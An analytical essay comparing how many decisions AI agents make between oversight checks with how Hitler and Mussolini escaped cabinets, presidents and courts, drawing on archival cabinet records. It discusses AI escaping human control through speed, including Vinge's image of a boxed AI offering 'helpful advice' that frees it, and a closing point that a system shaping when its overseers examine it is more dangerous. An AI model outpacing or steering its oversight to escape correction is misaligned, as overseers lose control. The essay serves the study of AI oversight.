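# How fast AI systems think compared with how often their overseers meet, and what extremist leaders show about the gap

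## What is being compared, and the argument built on it

On 30 January 1933, President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor of Germany. Only two other National Socialists joined the cabinet, and national conservatives held most of the remaining posts. The conservative vice-chancellor, Franz von Papen, had helped bring Hitler into office and thought the arrangement was safe. According to the caption of *Reich Chancellor Adolf Hitler with his Cabinet (January 30, 1933)*, a photograph in the online archive German History in Documents and Images, people heard him say that within two months the conservatives would have pushed Hitler "so far into the corner that he'll squeak".

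Papen expected to contain Hitler within the cabinet, where conservative ministers would outnumber the National Socialists and limit the chancellor's room for manoeuvre. Papen himself would be vice-chancellor, and German History in Documents and Images' *First Cabinet under Adolf Hitler (January 30, 1933)* describes his close ties to other ministers and to Hindenburg, who could dismiss a chancellor. This plan was called "taming". According to *Arnold Brecht on Paul von Hindenburg, Franz von Papen*, from the same collection, the conservatives avoided a direct confrontation with Hitler's movement because they wanted his stormtroopers as recruits for an enlarged army. Italian politicians had tried a similar approach with Benito Mussolini in 1922, and both attempts failed.

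A newer argument holds that advanced AI systems would be harder to keep in check than leaders of this kind, because an AI system can think and do far more between one meeting of its overseers and the next. An overseer is a person or body with the authority to stop or correct an actor, such as a president, a cabinet, a court, a general staff, or the safety board of a company that builds AI. The argument is about how quickly an actor deliberates and how deeply it plans. This is separate from how long a seizure of power takes from start to finish, since someone who plans slowly can still carry out a coup very quickly.

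The AI systems in question are mostly AI agents. A chatbot is AI in its most supervised form, because it answers a message and then does nothing until the person types again. An AI agent is given a goal and access to software tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a company's code. It then picks a step, carries it out with a tool, reads the result and picks the next step, sometimes hundreds of times, with little or no human direction.

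Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, introduce the idea to lawyers with an office vending machine. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of one, with instructions to choose the stock, set the prices, manage the inventory and turn a profit. Claude spotted a demand for specialty drinks and found suppliers. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, proposed to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and finished the month at a loss. When Anthropic tried again with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the shop in its own offices did much better, but the same system at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The sums were trivial, but Gardhouse and colleagues see a problem for oversight because such a system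 acts over long stretches while people monitor it only partially or occasionally.

Agents also work in teams. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who assigns several coding agents to the same software. One agent changes a shared interface, a second keeps updating a program that relies on the old interface, and a third runs tests. Each makes progress, but the product can still break, and the developer may learn of it some time later.

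### Cycles, intervals and the ratio between them

A decision cycle is one round of observing, judging, choosing and acting, after which the actor can adjust to what happened. The oversight interval is the time between two occasions on which an overseer routinely examines what the actor is doing. Dividing the interval by the length of the cycle gives the cycle ratio, the number of rounds the actor gets per examination:

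cycle ratio = oversight interval ÷ length of one decision cycle

Take a leader who makes one consequential decision a day and answers to a cabinet that meets once a week. Seven days divided by one day gives a cycle ratio of 7. Now take an AI system that completes a cycle every ten minutes, day and night, under a board that also meets once a week. A week has 10,080 minutes, so the ratio is 1,008. The overseers' calendar is the same in the two cases and the system gets 144 times as many rounds. Over a period as long as Papen's two months, call it sixty days, the overseers would hold eight or nine meetings. The leader would have made 60 decisions by the end and the system 8,640. (These are round figures for the sake of the arithmetic, and real leaders and real systems are messier.)

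To bring the ten-minute system down to the leader's ratio of 7, the board would have to examine it every 70 minutes, day and night, which no human board does.

But overseers can also act outside their schedule. A president can summon a chancellor between cabinet meetings, and an engineer can shut off a server on a Sunday. The alarm response time is the time an overseer needs to notice, understand and stop something outside the routine schedule. A stop button shortens only the last of these steps. If a company needs two hours in all, the ten-minute system completes twelve more cycles after things start to go wrong, whereas a leader who decides once a day would probably not complete even one. If the company needs five minutes, the system may not complete another cycle either, and the weekly board meeting hardly affects the outcome. Control can therefore be tight even when the cycle ratio is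 very large, provided somebody or something is watching between meetings and recognises trouble when it comes.

The cycle ratio counts decision cycles but doesn't measure the quality of the decisions. A leader with a ratio of 7 who decides well may get further than one with a ratio of 70 who decides badly. Military writers, who originated the idea of the decision cycle, have argued for decades about the relative importance of speed and quality.

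### Boyd's loop

John Boyd (1927–1997) was a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who spent his later career giving long briefings on how to win conflicts. His best-known idea is the "OODA loop", which stands for observe, orient, decide, act. A person observes what is happening, then orients by making sense of it using experience, habit, new information and their existing picture of the world. They then decide what to do and act, which changes the situation and gives them something new to observe.

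Boyd saw the same pattern in very different cases, including the dogfights between American F-86 and Soviet-built MiG-15 jets over Korea, the German campaign of 1940, and the Israeli raid on Entebbe airport in 1976. His slides, reproduced in Richards (2017), *The Essence of Strategy*, advise operating at "a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" or, better still, getting inside the adversary's cycle. An opponent sees a move and starts to work out a reply, but the situation changes before the reply is ready, so the reply no longer fits. After several rounds, the opponent's picture of the situation is so far from the facts that the opponent becomes confused, then disorganised, and may stop functioning as a unit. A slow overseer could suffer something similar. For example, a cabinet might meet on Monday to discuss what the chancellor did the previous Monday, when the chancellor has already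 changed the situation with six more decisions.

Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, rejects the popular version of Boyd, in which whoever goes round the loop faster wins, and writes that Boyd never claimed that faster looping gave a decisive advantage. Boyd's own presentation did make the misreading possible. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he was still describing the process as a straight sequence of steps in 1989, and he settled on a sketch only in the 1990s, after many attempts, when a simple circle proved inadequate. The sketch puts orientation at the centre. Most actions follow directly from orientation, without a separate decision, and it also shapes what the actor notices.

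If orientation drives the loop, speed cannot make up for poor judgement. An actor with a false picture who goes round twice as fast makes mistakes twice as fast, and an actor who misreads the feedback will not correct them on the next round. INFORMS's *OODA Loop* (2010) describes a short loop as the result of having the information and resources to produce actions that an opponent cannot match. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, warns against confusing tempo with merely outpacing the opponent, and cites Frans Osinga, who wrote a dissertation on Boyd, against equating speed with victory. Price's counterexample is the insurgent who operates slowly, keeps the initiative on a self-chosen timescale and outlasts the stronger army. Richards has another from industry, an early paper on carmakers that shortened their total design time by delaying decisions until they would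 never need to revisit them.

Richards cautions that sowing confusion can backfire when somebody other than the opponents decides who wins, as voters do in an election or customers in a market. It works in war because the opponents settle the outcome between themselves. A leader under a cabinet and a president is in a mixed position, because the people the leader is trying to outmanoeuvre can also remove the leader from office.

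### What counts as a decision

Jim Storr, a British officer whom Richards quotes, thinks the loop does not exist. He points out that an army division seems to need at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to execute it, so its loop should take 36 hours or longer. In the Gulf War, divisions reacted far faster. Storr thinks this is because observing, orienting and acting go on all the time, and commanders make decisions only occasionally as a consequence. If so, there may be no natural cycle to count, and a cycle ratio depends on what the person counting chooses to call a decision.

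People can easily underestimate this effect. In *RELIC*, Du and colleagues gave teams of eight AI agents software to build or repair and a procedure for proposing and adopting rules for their own work. Each run lasted 336 scheduling steps, and at each step the system selected an action for an agent. An average run used about 7.26 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. In the 60 runs that used two of the study's three models, the teams proposed 497 new working rules, a little over eight per run.

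Suppose a human overseer checked in once per run. The cycle ratio would be about seven million if each token counts as a small thought, 336 if we count actions, and 8 if we count changes in how the team works. The last figure is about the same as the ratio for the leader with a weekly cabinet. These results differ by a factor of nearly a million, even though the agents and their afternoon's work are the same in all three counts. Some of the 336 actions also involved no fresh thinking about what to do next, because a fixed scoring rule selected the teams' routine actions without calling a language model.

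The human side has the same problem. A chancellor thinks all day, gives one or two orders that matter, and changes strategy perhaps a few times a year. It is easy to exaggerate the gap by comparing the number of tokens an AI produces with the number of times a chancellor changes strategy.

For containment, the relevant speed is how often an actor can change something in the world and respond to the result, because an overseer might want to prevent or undo those actions. A decision cycle therefore has to include an action and the chance to adjust afterwards. Thinking takes up time within a cycle but doesn't complete one without an action. A change of strategy usually takes many cycles. Waiting also counts toward the length of a cycle. If an agent writes an email in three seconds but can do nothing further on that line of work until the answer arrives two days later, its cycle for that work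 is two days. Running a hundred copies of a system side by side may get more done, but it doesn't shorten the cycle of any one copy.

### The argument in five premises

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Extremist leaders escaped control partly by deciding faster than their overseers.
2. AI systems run many more decision cycles per oversight interval than those leaders did.
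3. Extra cycles yield better plans.
4. Those plans need not wait long for other people.
5. Overseers cannot speed up their oversight to match.

Therefore AI systems would be harder to contain than extremist leaders were.

The comparison depends on Premise 1, which is a claim about history. Someone who thinks Hitler got free through street violence, through popular support, or because the men around him did not much want to stop him can accept the other premises and still say that we can learn nothing about speed from his case. Because of the word "partly", the premise requires only that the difference in pace helped, so that the struggle would have gone differently with slower leaders or quicker overseers.

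Premise 2 is a question of measurement, and the answer depends on counting actions for both sides. Premise 3 requires that more rounds produce a better plan. A thousand rounds are better than seven only if the later ones still improve the plan, for example by catching an error or preparing for a reply the overseer has not yet made. If the plan stops improving after the twentieth round, the remaining rounds add nothing. Boyd's critics raise this objection.

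Premise 4 concerns external waits, the periods when a plan cannot advance until other people or physical processes respond. These waits can greatly shrink a cycle ratio. If every step of a plan needs the signature of an official who signs papers once a day, the ten-minute system gets only seven effective steps a week, the same as the leader. The argument depends on plans in which such waits are not the norm, or in which the system can do other useful work while it waits.

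Premise 5 is about the overseers. It requires both that routine examinations stay far apart and that the alarm response time stay long relative to the system's cycle. If only the first were true, a good alarm could still let the overseers act without waiting for the next examination.

If the five premises hold, they support the conclusion that, all else being equal, a difference in the pace of deliberation would make containment harder than it was in 1933. This comparison leaves out a great deal. For example, Hitler had a mass party and a private army when he took office, while an AI agent that manages a vending machine has neither.

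### Who argues this way

The speed half of the argument is at least as old as *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium (Vinge 1993). Vinge was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and still safely use what they produced. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited communication with masters who think a million times more slowly. Within some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. At that rate, a prisoner could think for ten years in about five minutes of the masters' time. Vinge called this kind of machine only "weakly" superhuman, and in the same passage he raised the best-known doubt about premise 3 by asking whether a dog's mind,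 run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after living a thousand years as a dog.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, has made the fullest recent version of this argument. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) expects that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people. His later essay *Control Inversion* argues that the gap in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make human control either impossible or meaningless, even if the system's aims were good. Its central analogy is a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the company's rate. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the company, or ten 40-hour working weeks. If the staff make one decision per company day and the executive reviews their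 work once per executive day, the cycle ratio is 50.

The newsletter Import AI retells the story and calls it quite persuasive. In its version, well-meaning staff find bureaucratic ways around a boss who is hardly ever available, because otherwise nothing would get done, and the boss gradually loses authority. Hitler's case is quite different, because he wanted to be rid of his colleagues. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise describes a loss of control without a coup, through a long series of sensible-looking decisions to hand things over to AI systems. Each decision saves time or money, and eventually commerce moves too fast for people to follow.

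AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* presents a broader, related argument. It holds that people lose control of the future if AI systems make most decisions, which might happen because the systems are faster, cheaper or better at thinking than people. The same page gives the counterargument that people own a great deal of software that far outperforms them and do not generally seem to lose power as a result.

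*Precedents for the Unprecedented* starts from history instead. The essay matches thirteen ways in which artificial superintelligence could go wrong with past cases, and reasons from human power-seekers with a modest edge to machines with a much larger one. It describes Bismarck as planning further ahead than his rivals and repeatedly presenting them with accomplished facts that they could have blocked in theory. Its example closest to premise 1 is Sam Altman, whom OpenAI's board dismissed as chief executive in November 2023. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had tried to remove him were on their way out. The essay treats him as someone who changes the situation faster than others can respond. Combining this kind of reasoning with Vinge's and Aguirre's gives roughly the five premises.

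Not everyone accepts the last of these claims. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI tools for advice and decision-making before the fastest changes arrive, and removing the bureaucratic barriers to using them in government. This makes sense only if overseers can become quicker. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reverses the point about speed, arguing that compulsory authorisation delays constrain the most efficient systems most, because they have so little wasted time for a delay to overlap with.

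## How many decisions extremist leaders made between their overseers' meetings

Premise 1 is that extremist leaders escaped control partly by deciding faster than their overseers. The weeks after Hitler's appointment are a good test because minutes survive from many of the meetings where someone could have objected. The period runs from 30 January 1933 to 24 March, when the Enabling Act came into force and allowed the government to make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. That is 54 days, counting both dates, slightly less than the two months Papen had given himself to corner Hitler.

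### Twelve decisions in 54 days

The list below includes only steps that Hitler took or pushed through himself, that changed the political situation, and whose effects he could observe before going further. Someone else might merge two of them or add five, so the total of twelve is rough.

| Date in 1933 | What Hitler settled | Overseer directly involved |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | New elections, in preference to an immediate ban on the Communist Party | Cabinet |
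| 31 January | An end to talks with the Catholic Centre Party | Cabinet |
| 3 February | A speech to the generals promising rearmament and expansion in the east | Army command |
| 4 February | A decree restricting newspapers and public meetings | President |
| 8 February | Priority for the armed forces in public spending | Cabinet |
| 20 February | An appeal to industrialists for election money | None |
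| 28 February | The Reichstag fire decree, which suspended basic rights | Cabinet and president |
| 7 March | An enabling act strong enough to override the constitution | Cabinet |
| 9 March | The takeover of Bavaria's government | None |
| 13 March | A propaganda ministry under Joseph Goebbels | President |
| 15 March | A very broad wording for the act, with a term of four years | Cabinet |
| 22–23 March | Promises to the Centre Party in return for its votes | Reichstag |

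In ten of the twelve cases, an overseer was present, signed the document or voted. One exception was a private fundraising meeting. According to Wikipedia's *Secret Meeting of 20 February 1933*, 20 to 25 industrialists attended, and the recorded proceeds were 2,071,000 Reichsmarks against a target of three million. The other exception was in Bavaria, where the fire decree had already given the national government the power to step in.

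Twelve decisions in 54 days make a decision cycle of four and a half days. The cabinet met on at least eight days in the same period. Morsey's *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933* (2010) contains minutes or agendas for 30 and 31 January and 7, 15, 20 and 24 March. *Cabinet Discussion on Budget Priorities (February 8, 1933)*, from German History in Documents and Images, adds 8 February, and Raithel (2000) cites cabinet minutes of 28 February. Eight is a minimum because Morsey chose documents that bear on the Enabling Act and left out ordinary business.

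President Hindenburg's chances to act are harder to count because nobody kept a full public list of his meetings with Hitler, but the decrees he signed are a usable substitute. According to Morsey, he issued 20 emergency decrees between 30 January and 23 March, and he could have refused any of them.

| Overseer | Occasions to act in the 54 days | Cycle ratio, counting the twelve main decisions | Cycle ratio, counting one decision a day |
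|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | 8 or more meeting days | 1.5 or less | 7 or less |
| President | 20 emergency decrees | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Reichstag | 2 sitting days (21 and 23 March) | 6 | 27 |
| Army command | 1 address by Hitler, apart from cabinet meetings | 12 | 54 |
| National courts | No ruling on any of the twelve | None can be calculated | None can be calculated |

These numbers are low. The cabinet met about as often as Hitler took a major step, and President Hindenburg signed new emergency powers more often than that. Hindenburg may have signed several decrees at one sitting, which would raise his ratio somewhat. The army's figure overstates how removed the army was from events, because the defence minister, General Werner von Blomberg, sat in the cabinet and could have objected at every meeting.

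Emergency decrees came more often under Hitler, less than three days apart on average. Morsey counts 136 for the years 1919 to 1923, or roughly one every twelve days from the time the constitution took effect. The faster pace could support premise 1, since an 85-year-old president who receives a new decree every third day may not read each one closely. But the presidency had been ruling by decree since 1930, and Morsey thinks the earlier practice had accustomed the public to a parliament that was shut out or shut itself out.

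### What the overseers did with their meetings

At the first cabinet meeting, on 30 January, Hitler raised the idea of banning the Communist Party and rejected it. He told the ministers that in his experience banning parties was pointless, that six million people stood behind this one, and that a general strike would hurt the economy more than an election would. Alfred Hugenberg, leader of the German National People's Party and minister for both the economy and agriculture, was less cautious. He argued for suppressing the Communists so that the remaining deputies could pass an enabling act, which he preferred to holding new elections.

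The next day, the government's second, Papen proposed that the coming election should be the last and that Germany should never return to parliamentary government. Hitler then turned this into a binding promise. Papen's own plan required other institutions, including parliament, to restrain the chancellor.

Hitler also did most of the relevant thinking in advance and partly in the open, so the overseers did not have to guess at the plan. In November 1932, 68 days before he took office, he wrote to Hindenburg's state secretary, Otto Meissner, that a future chancellor should obtain a majority for an enabling act with a defined purpose and a fixed term. Goebbels had noted in August that if the Reichstag refused such an act, it would be sent home. Wilhelm Frick, who became Hitler's interior minister, had got a similar law through the state parliament of Thuringia in March 1930, and he announced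 the national version in an interview before the first cabinet meeting.

The Centre Party had the best claim to be a serious examiner, because Hitler wanted its votes for the two-thirds majority that a change to the constitution required. Its deputies or their executive committee met at least seven times between 20 and 23 March. On that count, they met more often than Hitler made decisions. His assurances impressed them, but Morsey is clear that the deputies of the middle parties understood how much their vote meant. They voted for the act, while the 94 Social Democrats who attended voted against it.

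Two episodes fit premise 1 better, and one is the Reichstag fire decree. The Reichstag building burned on the evening of 27 February, and German History in Documents and Images' *Verordnung des Reichspräsidenten zum Schutz von Volk und Staat* describes how Hitler persuaded Hindenburg to issue the decree the following day. It suspended seven articles of the constitution, including those protecting personal liberty, free expression and the privacy of letters. Historians disagree about how far the text was improvised. APuZ (1964), the supplement to a German political weekly, discusses Hitler's remark to the cabinet that day about the "psychologically right moment". The decree applied "until further notice", and the speed with which it was issued may well be the reason. With a week to think, the justice minister or the president might have asked for an expiry date.

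Speed cannot explain what followed, because Hindenburg lived for another seventeen months and could have revoked the decree at any time. He saw thousands of arrests made under it and left it in force.

The other episode concerns the Enabling Act. The finance minister, Lutz Graf Schwerin von Krosigk, recalled in his memoirs that he and Johannes Popitz, who ran Prussia's finances, tried to narrow the act in cabinet. They wanted budget and credit laws to go through the Reichstag as before, and they asked for a list of the subjects the act would cover. Hitler agreed, but before the next meeting he settled the question with the party leaders. He then told the cabinet that the party leaders had accepted the act without asking for such limits, and that the cabinet need not be stricter than they were.

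This is close to what Boyd meant by getting inside an opponent's cycle. But the account comes from Krosigk, who was describing his own resistance and served Hitler as a minister until 1945. In the minutes of 15 March, his position is milder. He said that a separate law on government credit should go to the Reichstag. He also suggested a commission to list the first measures to be taken under the act, and Hitler called this very expedient. Even if Krosigk's account is right, the ministers were sitting in front of Hitler when he went back on the agreement, and they let the matter drop although they had time to insist on it.

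### How the intervals grew

What changed most in these months was the length of the oversight intervals, and Hitler was the one lengthening them.

Hitler began with the Reichstag. On 30 January he told the cabinet that it would be best if the deputies adjourned voluntarily. The next day he reported that the Centre Party would not guarantee a year's adjournment, and he chose to dissolve the Reichstag instead. Hindenburg signed the order on 1 February, and no Reichstag sat until 21 March, 50 days after Hitler's appointment. By then eleven of the twelve decisions had been made. In a campaign speech on 17 February, Ernst Oberfohren, who led Hugenberg's party in the Reichstag, said the next stage would be an enabling act, after which the deputies would go home for a year or two.

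By the time the Reichstag met, the government had removed many of the deputies who would have opposed it. None of the 81 Communist deputies took part, because police were holding or hunting them. Of the 120 Social Democrats, 26 were missing because they were under arrest or had fled. The governing parties also changed the rules of procedure so that absent deputies could count as present, in case the opposition walked out to deny them a quorum, but they turned out not to need the change.

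Hindenburg's own office helped lengthen the time between his checks on Hitler. On 15 March Hugenberg asked whether the president would have a part in laws made under the Enabling Act. Meissner, who ran the president's office, replied that this was unnecessary and that Hindenburg would not ask for one. Hitler had needed Hindenburg's signature 20 times in under eight weeks, but under the act he no longer needed it for legislation. Papen was also supposed to attend whenever Hitler reported to Hindenburg, so that the president would hear a second opinion. Ritthaler (1960), in *Eine Etappe auf Hitlers Weg zur ungeteilten Macht*, dates the end of that arrangement to late April.

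*Basislager der Forschung* (Hockerts, 2005), an account of the published Reich Chancellery records, gives six meetings of Hitler's cabinet for 1937 and one for 1938. The table's figures for earlier years are those commonly given in histories of the regime.

| Year | Cabinet meetings | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 (from 30 January) | 72 (unconfirmed) | 4.7 days |
| 1934 | 19 (unconfirmed) | 19 days |
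| 1935 | 12 (unconfirmed) | 30 days |
| 1936 | 4 (unconfirmed) | 92 days |
| 1937 | 6 | 61 days |
| 1938 | 1 (5 February) | No further meeting |

Writers repeat the figure of 72 without explaining what they count, so it deserves some suspicion. The records call most of these gatherings ministers' conferences. Counting two sessions on one day separately, or including talks among a few ministers, gives a higher total than counting only the days on which the full cabinet met. At a rate of 72 a year, the 54 days would contain eleven or twelve meetings. The eight that can be dated are consistent with that rate but fall well short of proving it. The average gap between meetings would be seven days if the true number for 1933 were a third lower, and three and a half if it were a third higher. At any of these rates, the cabinet met roughly weekly or more often in the year it lost control.

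Suppose Hitler kept making one major decision every four and a half days. His cycle ratio against the cabinet would have risen from about 1 in 1933 to between 13 and 14 in 1937, without his deciding any faster. The high ratio here is mostly a result of his escape from control. The cabinet had already lost its influence by the time it stopped meeting. Hartmannsgruber, who edited the later volumes of the records, writes in *Spiegel einer Diktatur* that already in 1933 it was no longer a place for discussion and joint decisions. Ministers increasingly settled draft laws by circulating papers, and the Reich Chancellery refereed their disputes.

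According to Akten der Reichskanzlei's *Ministerbesprechung vom 1. August 1934, 21.30 Uhr*, Hitler's ministers dealt that evening with a law on the headship of state and another on President Hindenburg's state funeral, while Hindenburg was still alive. He died the next morning. The first law merged his office with Hitler's, so Hitler took over the president's power to dismiss the chancellor.

On 13 December the cabinet met at a quarter past four, with Hitler, thirteen national ministers, Popitz and three state secretaries attending. *Ministerbesprechung vom 13. Dezember 1934, 16.15 Uhr*, in Akten der Reichskanzlei, records one item, a law allowing Hitler to name his own successor as both president and chancellor. The ministers adopted it unanimously, and the government never published it. The only surviving draft is in the handwriting of Hans-Heinrich Lammers, head of the Chancellery, and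 carries the same date. The editor concludes that Lammers probably read it aloud in the meeting, that no minister had a written copy beforehand, and that they approved it on the spot.

The meeting of 13 December was an overseer's examination of the actor only on paper, though it would count as one in any table of cycle ratios. Krosigk and Popitz, who had wanted a list of limits 21 months earlier, were both there. An examination requires that people see the proposal in time to think about it and that they can say no. The meeting met neither condition, and ten more like it would have lowered the ratio without adding any control.

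Hitler continued to create such bodies. A decree in the Reichsgesetzblatt (1938), the official law gazette, set up a secret cabinet council on 4 February 1938, one day before the last ordinary cabinet meeting. The council's members included Göring, Goebbels, Rudolf Hess and the heads of the army and navy. After the war, Göring testified that it had never met.

### The pace of a court

Courts are slow by design. The year before, on 20 July 1932, the national government had removed the elected government of Prussia, which held about three-fifths of Germany's population, and taken over its ministries and police. The Prussian ministers went to the constitutional court in Leipzig, which gave its judgment on 25 October, 97 days after the takeover. The court held that the ministers remained Prussia's lawful government and could still represent it in the upper house, but that the president could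 temporarily put a commissioner in charge of its administration, so the national government kept control of the police.

The defendant in this case was Papen, not Hitler. As chancellor in July 1932, Papen made himself Prussia's commissioner and took over the state government before a court could rule on it. Yet he later counted on institutions to contain Hitler as chancellor.

If somebody had brought a case against Hitler's government on its first day, a judgment at the same speed would have come on 7 May 1933, more than six weeks after the Enabling Act. At one major decision every four and a half days, Hitler would have made 21 by then. Of all the institutions in the German case, the courts fit premise 1 best, because they ordinarily took much longer to rule than a determined government took to make decisions, and the situation could change irreversibly while a case was pending.

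However, the court had a faster procedure. Prussia asked for a temporary order against the takeover, and the judges could have granted it on 25 July, five days after the takeover, but they refused. The Prussian ministers sued again in February 1933, after a new decree took away the powers the court had left them, but they never got a judgment.

Hitler's ministers regarded the courts as a possible obstacle. In March 1933 the government wanted to make arson retroactively punishable by death so that it could execute the man arrested in the burning Reichstag. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Kabinettsbesprechung über eine Gesetzesänderung nach dem Reichstagsbrand (7. März 1933)*, Popitz feared that the Supreme Court would not recognise such a decree as valid. Hitler, trying to deal with the judges before they had a case in front of them, said he would contact the court's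 president. The ministers expected him to speak to Hindenburg alone first.

### Seven months in Rome

The strongest evidence against premise 1 comes from Italy. On 10 June 1924 a group of Fascists abducted and killed Giacomo Matteotti, a Socialist deputy who had denounced violence and fraud in that spring's election. The evidence soon pointed to men close to Mussolini. He was then prime minister, but the king could dismiss him, parliament still functioned, the press was partly free and the army owed its loyalty to the crown. His opponents had 207 days between the killing and 3 January 1925, when he openly took responsibility for Fascist violence and dared them to act.

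Mussolini hesitated during this time and did not outpace anyone. He gave up the interior ministry to a man the king found more acceptable, and he let his own followers see that he was unsure. The overseers had several occasions to act. The Senate debated the affair in late June and supported the government by 225 votes to 21. Searchers found Matteotti's body in August, and the Chamber of Deputies reopened in November. At the end of December a newspaper published a statement by Mussolini's former press chief that implicated him in earlier attacks. The militia's commanders then demanded that he do something, and he gave the speech within days.

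The king, Victor Emmanuel III, reportedly told opposition leaders that the two houses of parliament were his eyes and ears. Most of the opposition had walked out of the Chamber in protest and was waiting for the king to act, and Mussolini's list held about two-thirds of the seats anyway. The generals took no action without the king. Each overseer could say that another should act, and each had a reason to prefer Mussolini to whatever might replace him. The king and the army feared disorder and the left, and many liberals in the Senate hoped that holding office would moderate him.

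A defender of premise 1 could reply that Mussolini's crucial escape from oversight came earlier, in October 1922, when the king refused to sign an order for martial law and invited him to form a government. Perhaps the overseers had lost their nerve by 1924. But then the cause would be lost nerve rather than the speed of the leader's decisions. If seven months of delay by Mussolini did not help his overseers, it is hard to see why a few more days between decrees would have helped the German ones.

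### A dictator who avoided his desk

Hitler is also an odd example of a fast decider. According to Hartmannsgruber, he avoided working through files, took reports orally and gave instructions the same way, often in passing, so historians rarely find an order in his own hand. Fritz Wiedemann, one of his adjutants from 1935, recalled that it was hard to get a definite answer from him on almost any question, and that he believed many problems went away if left alone. Some of these habits developed late. People who worked with him recalled that he kept fairly regular office hours while Hindenburg was alive, so one cannot simply assume that he was as disorganized in the spring of 1933 as he was in the later 1930s.

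Hockerts reports that Lammers put 552 matters before Hitler in 1937, about three every two days and 92 for each of that year's six cabinet meetings. If we treated every one as a decision, the cycle ratio would be 92. But the matters varied enormously. One was a transport ministry proposal to change car number plates to white on black, and Hitler left them as they were. Lammers reported some matters only for information, and the count leaves out the terror apparatus of the SS and most of foreign and military policy, which bypassed the Chancellery. The true ratio could therefore be higher or lower than 92.

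One of the 552 concerned several hundred children of German women and Black soldiers of the French occupation after the First World War. In April 1937 Hitler ordered their compulsory sterilisation. The Foreign Office advised strongly against it, warning that other countries would call it a monstrous cruelty and that it was illegal under German law. It said the other ministries had similar doubts, and proposed interning the children in a labour camp and later deporting them instead. Lammers presented the objection in May, but Hitler insisted. The ministries had objected in time, but by then nobody had the authority to stop him, and officials carried out the order.

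Ian Kershaw's 1993 essay *Working Towards the Führer* offers an explanation, which many historians have adopted, of how a regime led like this could move so quickly. The title comes from a February 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, a state secretary in the Prussian agriculture ministry. Willikens told officials that Hitler could hardly order everything he intended from above, and that everyone had a duty to work towards him along the lines he would wish. Kershaw argues that party men, civil servants, doctors and businessmen did this out of a mixture of belief, ambition and private advantage. They guessed at what Hitler wanted and competed to supply it. He approved the results, ignored them or occasionally stopped them, and policy became more extreme without a steady flow of orders.

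Hitler took one major step every four or five days, but thousands of local leaders were also acting on their own, and an overseer who watched only the chancellor would have missed most of what was happening. On 9 March 1933, for example, the national takeover of Bavaria added to pressure from stormtroopers already in the streets of Munich. The movement as a whole acted far more often than its leader because many people were making fairly ordinary decisions at the same time, without anyone thinking or planning unusually fast.

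### Why the overseers failed to stop him

Three other explanations compete with tempo, and each has better support in the minutes.

Misjudgement is the easiest to document. Hindenburg appointed Hitler believing he had constrained him too tightly to use the state's power as he liked. Ritthaler documents a similar mistake by Hugenberg at greater length. Under its final clause, the Enabling Act would lapse if a different government replaced the present one. Hugenberg's departure might have put the Act's legal basis in doubt, which gave him some leverage, but he hardly used it. In May he handed his party over to a deputy and concentrated on his ministries, expecting a recovery in farming to make him untouchable. But National Socialist propagandists could ignore his small successes and credit any large one to Hitler. On 21 June the government dissolved his party's youth and self-defence leagues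 across the country, and Hitler assured him the same day that he wished to keep to their pact. Hugenberg was out of office before the end of the month.

Speed played a part in this, because Hugenberg needed months for his plan and Hitler needed weeks. But even with twice the time, Hugenberg would still have been waiting for credit that his rival controlled.

Shared aims mattered even more in the first weeks. The conservatives wanted the Communists suppressed, parliament out of the way and the army enlarged. German History in Documents and Images' *Kabinettsbesprechung über die Prioritäten des Staatshaushaltes (8. Februar 1933)* records that when Hitler put the armed forces first in the budget discussion, the ministers agreed to see the whole budget for 1933, then work out what they could do for the army, and only then see what remained for waterways. Ritthaler says the army and the president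 were the two obstacles that gave way more easily than anyone had expected. Both hoped Hitler would end the country's troubles, rather than seeing him as a stopgap, and were prepared to treat his movement's excesses as teething problems. Hugenberg tried to place a trusted deputy beside Blomberg to watch him, but quickly failed. Ritthaler heard that spring that when other members of Hugenberg's party later looked to Blomberg for support, he brusquely refused to interfere in politics.

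Fear grew over the weeks, especially among those outside the cabinet. On 7 March Göring proposed telling the Centre that all its civil servants would lose their posts if it opposed the act. Two days later Frick said publicly that Communist deputies would be learning useful work in concentration camps when the Reichstag met. In late May, by one account, Hitler threatened a delegation from Hugenberg's party with three days of bloodshed by his stormtroopers. Fear explains much of why fewer people objected as the year went on, and why a second chance to object was less useful than the first. It does not explain the cabinet of 30 January, whose members still held most of the posts and had the president behind them.

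Premise 1 requires only that the difference in pace helped, which is plausible for two or three episodes. A week's delay might have produced a milder fire decree, and a faster court might have kept Papen, and later Göring, from controlling the Prussian police, the country's largest force outside the army. But the evidence contradicts Premise 1 as a general explanation of how these men escaped control. The cabinet and president had a cycle ratio near or below one when they could still have dismissed Hitler, and they used their meetings to help him. Mussolini's overseers had seven months to act.

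One conclusion that people who worry about AI can draw from this is that frequent meetings are no safeguard. A company's safety board could meet every day and still resemble the German cabinet of 1934 if its members see a proposal only when somebody reads it out, want the system to succeed for their own reasons, or have no practical way to refuse. On this view, a low cycle ratio is falsely reassuring, and a system that can influence when and how its overseers examine it is more dangerous than one that only works quickly between examinations.
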